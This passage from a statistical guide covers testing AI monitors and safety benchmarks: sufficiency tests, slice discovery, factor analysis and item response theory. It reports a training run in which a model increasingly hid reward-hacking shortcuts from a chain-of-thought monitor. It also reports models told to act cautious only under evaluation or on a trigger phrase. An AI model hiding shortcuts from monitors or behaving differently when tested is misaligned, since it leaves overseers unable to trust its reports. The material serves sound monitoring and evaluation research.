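3. On the other half, calculate each model's squared error for every run, and subtract the full model's error from the features-only model's error.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error. A result above about 1.6 is evidence, at the 5% level, that the features are not sufficient.

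*The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) explains why to compare predictions. Once the features are known, the average outcome depends on extra information exactly when that information can reduce the squared prediction error.

Suppose the held-out half includes 100 runs with identical features, in which the agent deleted a folder, and 40 of them are harmful. The features-only model gives every run a 40% probability of harm, so its average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The full record shows whether the user asked for the deletion:

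| | Runs | Harmful | Full model's prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for the deletion | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.09 |
| User did not ask | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.21 |
| All | 100 | 40 | – | 0.15 |

The error falls by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.023, so the improvement is almost four standard errors from zero.

The features-only model has to be flexible. If it is a weighted sum and the real relation is not, the full model may outperform it only because it combines the same features better. The designer should also remove from the record anything added after the harm was discovered, such as an incident ticket, because it would reveal the answer.

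The labelled runs do not have to be a random sample of all runs, so the designer can combine the 200 flagged runs with the 500 from the audit. The monitor flags runs based only on their features, so labelling a larger share of flagged runs does not change the relation between the features, the rest of the record and harm. But only 3 of the 93 harmful runs in the combined set are unflagged, so the test would have little power to detect an omission that matters only among unflagged runs.

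#### The permutation version

A permutation test avoids relying on the standard error, which can be unreliable when harmful runs are rare. It starts from the same full model, fitted on the first half of the data:

1. Group the held-out runs that have identical features.
2. Calculate the full model's average squared error.
3. Within each group, shuffle the extra information among the runs, but leave their features and labels in place. Calculate the error again.
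4. Repeat step 3 at least 999 times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an error as low as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If the features are sufficient, the extra information is unrelated to harm within a group, so shuffling it there should not change the error on average. In the example, the real error is 0.15. The shuffled errors average 0.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 999 shuffles would almost certainly give the lowest possible p-value, 0.001. The test of experts' judgement by Alur and colleagues works the same way, with pairs of cases as the groups and an expert's judgement as the extra information.

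This test shows that the extra information is related to harm, but not that the full model uses it well. A badly fitted full model can beat its shuffled versions and still predict worse than a model using the features alone, so both comparisons are worth reporting.

#### A shortcut that can miss an omission

Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure tests one extra fact at a time. It predicts both the outcome and the extra fact from the features, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. It is simple and works with any good prediction method. However, *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* points out that it has no power when the relation averages out to zero.

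Suppose the monitor records the type of task but not the time of day. If payments are more often harmful at night and maintenance jobs less often, the two effects can cancel. Comparing predictions would still reveal the omission if the full model allows the effect of time to depend on the task.

### Searching for groups of errors

A failed sufficiency test shows that something is missing without saying what. Slice discovery looks for an answer by searching for slices, coherent subgroups of cases, in which a model makes unusually many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal version of the problem. Let S be 1 for cases in a slice and 0 for the rest. The model underperforms on the slice if

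E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε,

where ℓ is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and ε is the smallest gap that matters. The method receives the model and a set of labelled cases, but not S, and returns several rules that each pick out a group. It succeeds if every real slice has a rule ψ with

P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β,

where β is a chosen threshold. In other words, enough of the cases that the rule picks must belong to the slice. The rule does not have to find the whole slice, so a successful result can still greatly understate how many cases are affected.

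Domino, the method they propose, has three steps:

1. Convert every case into a vector with a model such as CLIP, which learned from images with captions and gives matching images and texts similar vectors.
2. Sort the cases into clusters using the vectors, the correct labels and the model's predictions together, so that each cluster contains similar cases with similar errors.
3. Describe each cluster with the text whose vector matches it best.

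Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a model did worse on a known slice because the slice was rare, because it had more labelling errors, or because the model relied on a correlation that failed there, such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

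To use a method like this on the agent monitor, the designer would convert the transcripts into vectors and treat the monitor's flags as predictions of harm. The audit has only three missed runs, too few to form a cluster. The 110 false alarms would dominate the results, and they may have different causes. The designer therefore needs to collect more missed runs before searching for clusters, for example from incident reports or a second audit of suspicious runs.

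### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Clustering often produces groups with many errors but no clear theme. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, therefore search for high error and coherence at the same time. Their method, MCSD, links each case to its nearest neighbours and gives case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. It then maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

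where ℓᵢ is now the model's loss on case i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is one of the nearest neighbours of case i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of coherence. The weights may add up to no more than a fixed share of the cases, and those with the highest weights form the slice.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on the benchmark from the Domino work. The figures show what percentage of the ten most typical cases in the discovered slice belonged to the real one:

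| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

The benchmark has a weakness similar to that of the monitor's test set. It can include only slices that someone has already labelled, so a method gets no credit for finding a problem nobody had thought of. Yu and colleagues raise this objection and propose their coherence measure, which needs no labelled slices, as another way to compare methods.

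*AIA²* (2026) changes the input to the clustering by joining a vector for each case's content to a vector for the model's predictions. It uses both because content doesn't show how the model behaves, and clustering on predictions alone puts unrelated cases together.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that most methods get their explanations from a separate language model, which may have nothing to do with why the original model failed. Their own method works on models that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a picture of a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those concepts. It has three steps:

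1. Find the concepts whose values have the most influence on the model's wrong predictions.
2. Cluster the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cases belong to it.

This method suits a monitor with named features because it can show that the monitor often measures one of them wrongly. But its explanations can use only concepts on the existing list, so it cannot be used to identify a missing feature.

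Other methods start with descriptions instead of clusters. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), recent work often has people or language models tag every case with attributes and then compares error rates between tags. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, has a language model propose reasons why an image model might fail, finds matching cases and tests whether errors are more common among them. Language models are used in a similar way to propose statistics for simulation-based checks. Such methods can suggest a feature the designer overlooked, as long as the record contains some trace of it.

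### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

A slice is useful only if somebody can work out what its cases have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this, using 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the model's errors marked, and described where they thought the model did worse. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of errors.

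The researchers then gathered new images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
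| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The tools seem to help, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices and about half of those based on PlaneSpot's were wrong.

A clear theme did not make a description more reliable. For slices from the two tools, the number of images that matched a description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

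Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools look for errors. A tool may show 15 photographs of giraffes behind fences that the model got wrong, and leave out many similar photographs that the model got right. The photographs shown do have fences in common, but the fences are not causing the errors.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices from the two tools and all different for 30%. A team should therefore ask several people to describe each slice separately and test every description.

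### Confirming a slice on fresh data

A slice found by searching for errors will nearly always have a high error rate in the data searched. To confirm the slice, the designer has to turn its description into a yes-or-no property, find new cases with and without that property, and compare their error rates.

Language models make it much easier to find those cases. Yang and colleagues' system, SemSlicer, turns a criterion such as "related to Muslims" into a question and has a language model answer it for every text in a dataset. A search for the words "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

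Suppose two of the three missed runs in the audit involved deletions that the user had not requested. A language model reads the other unflagged runs and marks 300 that seem to fit this description. Reviewers then read 100 of the marked runs and 100 of the unmarked ones, without knowing which group each run came from. If they find 13 harmful runs among the marked ones and none among the others, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The 13% rate among the marked runs also suggests that about 39 of the estimated 59 missed runs are of this kind.

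With many candidate descriptions, some will look convincing by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for this situation:

1. Fix the list of properties before looking at the errors, and divide the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between cases with and without each property.
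3. Create decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no values among the cases, and calculate the same difference for them.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (L/K) × D/R is at most 10%. Here L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of each that pass the threshold.
5. Report a property only if the difference in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

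If 12 of 200 decoys pass a threshold, the chance pass rate is about 6%. Out of 10 real properties, about 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 would then pass by chance alone. If 6 of the 10 pass, chance accounts for about 10% of those passes.

They tried this on 160 questions that required a language model to look up codes in linked tables. The error rate was 65% for questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% for the others, and JANUS confirmed the difference. It confirmed none of the properties they tested on samples from two public benchmarks, but those samples had only 150 and 115 questions.

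Small samples are the main obstacle. In simulations with sample sizes like these, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points or more. Failing to confirm a slice in a small audit is therefore little reason to dismiss it.

A standard alternative produced slightly fewer false alarms than JANUS. It calculates a p-value for each property by shuffling, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the L p-values, compares the kth smallest with k × 10%/L, and keeps every property up to the last one that passes. With the same holdout check afterwards, it confirmed the same six properties in the lookup test. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real differences, it reported a false difference in about 1.5% of simulations, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS.

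### When a feature stops being informative

The features a monitor relies on may stop being sufficient if further training changes the model it watches. Many monitors now read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the advantage may not last if training methods, data or scale change.

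*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning itself. It looked for cases of reward hacking.

During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with what the report calls "thought visibility" removed, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. These results come from only one pair of runs, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

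A monitor that looked only for mentions of shortcuts could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. Its designer would have seen far fewer mentions and might have concluded that the model had improved, although shortcuts had become more common.

To detect such a change, the designer has to identify shortcuts without using the reasoning, for example by having reviewers inspect the solutions, and then measure how often the reasoning mentions them. Comparing about 45 confirmed shortcuts from before training with 45 from after would detect a drop of this size 80% of the time. Rerunning the monitor on its old test set would not reveal the drop, because the model produced the reasoning in those examples before training.

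## Checking the categories of an evaluation

A table of category scores condenses hundreds of answers into a few numbers, much as a monitor's features condense a long record. Suppose an evaluation gives an AI model 85% for mathematics, 78% for history and 91% for safety. Anyone who relies on these figures makes three assumptions:

- Each category measures one thing. If the history questions draw on unrelated abilities, no single number can describe how well a model answers them.
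- The categories differ from each other. If the mathematics and history scores always rise and fall together, the table reports the same quantity twice.
- Nothing else links the questions. Among models with the same level in every category, success on one question should not predict success on another. Psychologists call this local independence, and it is a form of sufficiency.

One model's scores cannot test these assumptions, because the evidence lies in how scores vary together across many models.

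### Convergent and discriminant validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait in its name. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces two of its requirements to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability correlate with each other. Discriminant validity means that they correlate less with tests of other abilities.

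MATH and FrontierMath both contain mathematics problems. If scores on them correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on geography trivia, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, even if the models can solve the problems.

Suppose two mathematics tests, A and B, correlate at 0.64 across models, and so do two history tests, C and D. Each mathematics test correlates with each history test at 0.32. These tests meet both requirements.

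Short categories can look more distinct than they are, because random error in the scores weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one category × reliability of the other).

A category's reliability is the correlation its scores would have with scores on a second, equally good set of questions. If two categories correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. The categories are then nearly the same, although the 0.72 makes them look more distinct.

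### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations between scores by latent factors, unobserved quantities that several scores share. With a single factor f, the model for score j is

xⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ,

where the loading λⱼ is the strength of the score's dependence on the factor, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between scores j and k is λⱼλₖ.

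Four tests are enough to show that a single-factor model is wrong. Under this model, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D must equal the correlation of A with C times that of B with D, since both products are λ_Aλ_Bλ_Cλ_D. In the example, the first product is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 and the second is 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.10, so a single factor cannot explain the correlations. The best single factor predicts a correlation of 0.43 for every pair, which is too low within each subject and too high between subjects.

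With several factors, the model becomes x = Lf + e, and the correlations it implies are

Σ = LΦL′ + E,

where L contains the loadings, Φ the correlations between factors and E the variances and covariances of the errors. The three assumptions behind a table of categories are claims about these matrices. Each score loads on only one factor, the correlations in Φ are well below 1, and E has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. In the example, loadings of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between a mathematics factor and a history factor reproduce every correlation exactly, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

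An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings freely. A confirmatory analysis fixes some of them at zero in advance, so it can test the official categories directly. A common measure of misfit is the root mean square error of approximation,

RMSEA = √[(χ² − d) / (d(n − 1))],

where χ² measures the gap between the real correlations and the implied ones, d is the number of degrees of freedom and n the number of models tested. By convention, a value below 0.06 is a close fit. Another measure, the comparative fit index (CFI), starts from the misfit of a model with no correlations at all and gives the share of it that the structure removes. The usual threshold is 0.95.

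### Item response theory

Most benchmark questions have only two outcomes, pass or fail. Item response theory models the probability of a pass on each question. Its two-parameter version is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. If b = 0 and a = 1.5, a model with θ = 1 passes 82% of the time and a model with θ = −1 passes 18% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the question says much less about which model is better.

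For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter c allows for guessing:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With four options, c is about 0.25. A fit estimates the abilities and the question parameters together from all the answers. Unlike raw percentages, the estimated abilities are comparable even when models have answered different questions.

Local independence means the probability of a set of answers, given θ, is the product of the separate probabilities. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of two questions, it should pass both 64% of the time. If the second question reuses the answer to the first, the true rate could be close to 80%, and the two questions provide little more information than one.

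### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied both methods to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026). They collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 prompts. For each benchmark, they fitted a two-parameter model that treats the answer the benchmark rewards as a pass. This gave each language model eight ability estimates. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 134 language models with a valid score for every retained prompt.

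A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. With eight scores and 134 models, that corresponds to a χ² of about 290, compared with about 20 if the one-factor structure were right. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

| Benchmark | Described as a test of | Scored by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
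| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
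| AdvBench | Harm refusal | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

Five benchmarks are all described as measuring harm refusal, but they fall on three different factors. Averaging them under one heading would mix quantities that vary separately. The factor for refusal strictness has a correlation of 0.01 with the factor for truthfulness and 0.65 with the factor for contextual harm.

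The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. One version kept three factors and another kept two. They also fitted models directly to the individual answers. Two factors did best on one criterion, but predictions for held-out language models improved clearly up to three. The RMSEA never reached the threshold for a close fit, which can happen when there are only a few scores.

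The names of the factors are less certain still. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe them as summaries of which benchmarks correlate, not necessarily as validated constructs. The table suggests that the scoring method could explain the grouping instead. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the first group, and a search for set phrases scored both in the last. Two benchmarks can correlate because their scoring makes the same mistakes. Rescoring all the saved answers with one method and repeating the factor analysis would show how much of the grouping remains.

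### A total that adds opposed quantities

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and models score higher when they answer them. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, models score higher when they refuse harmful requests. Scores on these two benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.89, and with scores on OR-Bench-Hard at −0.67 and −0.77 respectively. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones.

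Suppose someone puts the three scores on a common scale and adds them up. The variance of the total is

3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) = 1.9,

and its covariance with OR-Bench-Hard is 1 − 0.67 − 0.77 = −0.44. The correlation between the total and this benchmark is then −0.44/√1.9 = −0.32. Models with a higher total tend to be worse at answering harmless requests, even though the total includes a benchmark for exactly that.

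This happens because the average counts refusal twice and compliance once. If stricter training raises HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by 10 points each and lowers OR-Bench-Hard by 15, the average still rises by almost 2 points. A developer who tracked only the average would record an improvement in safety.

Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before adding them makes the total more coherent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 chosen prompts could reproduce the ranking of models by the full total. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.79 with the original scores and 0.96 after the reversal. With 25 random prompts and the total of all eight benchmarks, the reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method of choosing prompts achieved.

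However, the reversed total measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would get the highest possible score. Analysing correlations cannot settle how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable to prevent one harm, because that is a value judgement.

### When one model does not fit the scale

Even if a scale works for most models, it can mislead about a particular one. A person-fit statistic compares the likelihood ℓ of a model's answers with the likelihood expected at its estimated ability:

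l_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ.

A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets a very negative value, even if its total looks ordinary.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models that were told an evaluation was under way and instructed to be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied only to one category of harm, and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of the single-category runs and 97% of the trigger-phrase runs.

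When the instruction applied to every prompt, the statistic caught only 35% of runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a stricter ordinary model. A comparison with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. Models trained to evade such checks could be harder to catch than models that follow an instruction.

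### Six candidate structures for six benchmarks

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran a confirmatory analysis on a much larger collection of over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge, following instructions, mathematics, graduate-level science, mixed reasoning tasks and reasoning about stories. They contain about 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once, so the researchers repeatedly drew small random sets of questions from each benchmark, fitted six structures to every set and combined the results.

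They also refitted the structures after shuffling which questions belonged to which benchmark. A flexible structure can fit well just because it has many parameters to adjust, and the shuffled version shows how well it fits when the categories are meaningless.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers | CFI | CFI with shuffled categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent categories | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
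| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.76 | – |
| General factor acting through the categories | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlated categories | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| General factor plus independent categories (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| General factor plus correlated categories | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A leaderboard that treats each benchmark as a separate ability assumes the first structure, in which the categories are unrelated. This structure ties for the best prediction of held-out answers, with an AUC of 0.95, but fits the correlations by far the worst. It probably predicts well because a model's results on other mathematics questions are enough to predict its answer to a new one. That prediction does not use the relation between mathematics and any other category, so its accuracy does not test whether the categories are unrelated.

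The most flexible structure fits the correlations best, but its AUC is only 0.77, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which does well on both measures. In this structure, every answer depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. They caution that with data from people, it tends to exaggerate the general factor and to absorb links between questions that have nothing to do with ability.

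Shuffling the categories makes the independent structure fit much worse, so the categories carry real information. But they explain less of the correlations than the fit of the flexible structures suggests. Compared with one general factor, the bifactor structure raises the CFI by 0.083 with the real categories and by 0.037 with shuffled ones, so almost half of the improvement comes from flexibility alone. For the most flexible structure, the increases are 0.126 and 0.109. The RMSEA is stronger evidence for the categories, since it falls from 0.059 to 0.049 when the real categories are added to the general factor, but only to 0.058 with shuffled ones.

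The choice of structure matters most at the top of the leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after accounting for how questions and groups of models differ, the new ranking correlated with the official one at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the official top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

### Locating the leftover links

RMSEA measures only overall misfit, so Hardy and colleagues used the Lagrange multiplier test on pairs of questions to find which ones caused it. For each pair, the test estimates how much correlation the structure leaves unexplained. Thirty questions make 435 pairs, and about 22 of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the researchers looked for patterns that recurred across many random sets of questions.

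Under all six structures, the links between benchmarks were on the whole stronger than the structure implied, and some links between questions persisted even under the best-fitting ones. One possible cause is a trait that affects questions in several categories, such as whether a model follows the required answer format. If this trait z has variance σ² and affects questions j and k with strengths bⱼ and bₖ, leaving it out creates an extra covariance of

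bⱼbₖσ².

If the trait has a variance of 1 and affects two questions with a strength of 0.3 each, it adds 0.09 to their covariance. This is small for one pair, but it occurs in every pair of questions that the trait affects. The test cannot identify the cause, because two questions with nearly the same content would show a similar extra covariance. A designer has to read the linked questions, or rescore the answers without the format requirement and see whether the link disappears.

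The clearest exception to the general pattern was the link between following instructions and reasoning about stories, which was weaker in the data than the structures implied. Another part of the study may explain why. Models with instruction tuning or a chat template scored higher on the factor specific to following instructions (+1.82) and lower on the one specific to stories (−1.03). The second estimate was much less stable, and neither shows that the tuning caused the difference. If the trade-off is real, an average of the two benchmarks has the same flaw as the safety total.

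### Does the general factor only reflect size?

Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so a general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns tests this with 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 groups of reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis finds one dominant factor, which accounts for 72% of the scores' shared variance. A model's parameter count predicts 47% of the variation in this factor.

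Kearns then adds model size to the analysis and transforms the percentages, because a rise from 90% to 95% reflects a bigger change in ability than a rise from 50% to 55%. The dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an artifact of model size.

Kearns's other results give reasons to doubt this conclusion. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowers their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. The transformation without any information about size already gives factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, so adding size did not split the dominant factor. Exploratory factors are also not unique. For any invertible matrix R,

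Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f),

so an analyst can redivide the same explained variance among different factors without changing the fit. The size of the largest factor therefore depends partly on how the software chooses among equivalent solutions.

Model size probably explains a good part of the general factor, but not all of it. Whatever the cause, most rows in a table of categories repeat information about overall strength. To find out what the categories add, a designer can regress each score on the logarithm of the number of parameters and correlate the residuals. This is rarely possible for closed models, because their developers usually keep the parameter count secret.

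### Related models are not independent cases

Many of the 4,000 models on the leaderboard are modified copies or mixtures of a few originals. Related models tend to pass and fail the same questions, so the data contain much less evidence than the count suggests. If N models come in families of m, and the correlation within a family is ρ, the effective number of models is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

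If 4,000 models come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, they are equivalent to about 490 independent models. A large family can also create a factor that describes only that family's peculiarities.

Hardy and colleagues allow for differences between the groups that submitted models when they estimate the effects of size and tuning, but not when they compare the six structures. Their estimates suggest that these differences matter, because facts about who submitted a model explain about 9% of the variation in scores, while its architecture explains 4%. The safety study has the same problem on a smaller scale, since 36 of its 192 models come from one developer, Alibaba.

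One response is to remove near-copies and repeat the analysis. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac reduced an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 this way, and a general factor still accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Another response is to resample whole families of models when calculating the uncertainty of a correlation.

A designer with few models can still check whether two scores are positively or negatively correlated. For a correlation of −0.7, the 95% interval runs from −0.78 to −0.60 with 134 independent models and from −0.87 to −0.37 with 20. The interval with 20 models is narrow enough to show that the correlation is negative, but far too wide to determine the number of factors.

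### What a factor says about one model

A factor describes differences between models, so an ability that all the models have to the same degree does not produce one. If every model refused every harmful request, scores on the refusal benchmarks would have no variance and the refusal factor would disappear, even though the models could still refuse. The factor would reappear if someone added a model that complied.

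Whether this makes factors unsuitable for measuring capabilities depends on what construct validity requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three positions:

- Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. For a language model, this would mean finding something inside the model that corresponds to reasoning, for example, and produces the answers.
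- Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the score.
- Cronbach and Meehl define an attribute by its relations to other attributes and to observable results, which they call a nomological network. A test is valid if its scores show the relations that the network predicts.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's position for language models, because research on the models' inner workings has so far mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition. On this position, a factor can be useful without being a cause inside any model. However, researchers have to state the expected relations before collecting the scores, or almost any pattern of correlations could count as confirmation.

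A correlation between models is also weak evidence of what happens when one model changes. Models that refuse harmful requests more often tend to refuse harmless ones more often, but this could come from how developers usually train them, and a different method might improve both scores. To test the trade-off within one model, a designer can run both kinds of benchmark before and after a single change, such as adding an instruction to be cautious.

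### Comparing scores with outside work

Factor analysis uses only benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether the benchmarks as a group miss something. Checking for that requires an outside reference, such as the set of tasks that the research group Epoch AI took from its own work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

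*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

The same comparison had a different outcome a month earlier, when Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were two points apart on the index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that these two leaders scored 65% on average on the real tasks. Models that are close on the index can therefore be close or far apart in actual work. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the gap could differ elsewhere.

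Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores and real work diverge. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. These practices can shift scores on many benchmarks in the same direction, which would strengthen the correlations between them. A researcher using factor analysis could then mistake this shared effect for ability.

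The index can also hide differences that appear in its own benchmarks. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone using the overall score to choose a model for writing software would pick the wrong one.

### Average and consistent success

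Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks, but neither it nor the other five models met the standard for employees on any of them. Each part done well raises the average, but an employer may need every essential part to be right in the same piece of work.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows a similar gap on easy questions, which come in families of four variants. The best models' failures cluster in 14.2% of these families. The models average 97% overall, so they must have answered about 79% of the questions in those families correctly (0.858 + 0.142 × 0.79 = 0.97).

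This pattern is also a failure of local independence. Answers to variants of one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they are not independent evidence about a category. With 136 families in 20 categories, each category has only about seven. A category score based on 27 questions may therefore contain little more information than a score based on seven independent questions.

The categories still help locate failures. Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show how badly it sometimes does. A table with each category's average and share of families with no failures would show where a model is unreliable.

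## Deciding whether a misfit matters and what to change

George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, and later added that some are useful. If he was right, every reward, monitor and evaluation will fail a specification test once the sample is large enough, so a failed test may seem to show only that the designer had plenty of data. David Cox, another statistician, objected in 1995 that the slogan is unhelpful because models are meant to simplify reality.

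Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, accept that every model used in social science is false, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject it. A model only has to resemble the real process closely enough, in the respects that matter, for conclusions based on it to be reliable. Gelman and Shalizi check models to learn how the models fail, because the effect of a misfit on the quantities of interest can range from none to profound.

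### Statistical and practical significance

A test result depends on the sample size as well as the size of the misfit. If the interaction between correctness and completeness were only 0.02 instead of 1, with grading noise of 0.1, a test on 1,000 random answers would have a standard error of 0.035 and detect the interaction about 9% of the time. With 100,000 answers, the standard error would be 0.0035, and the estimate of the same small interaction would typically be almost six standard errors from zero.

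It is therefore better to decide in advance how large a misfit could be without changing any decision, and to compare that limit with a 95% confidence interval. If the limit is an interaction of 0.1, the designer might find:

- An interval from 0.013 to 0.027. The misfit is real but too small to matter.
- An interval from 0.93 to 1.07. The misfit matters.
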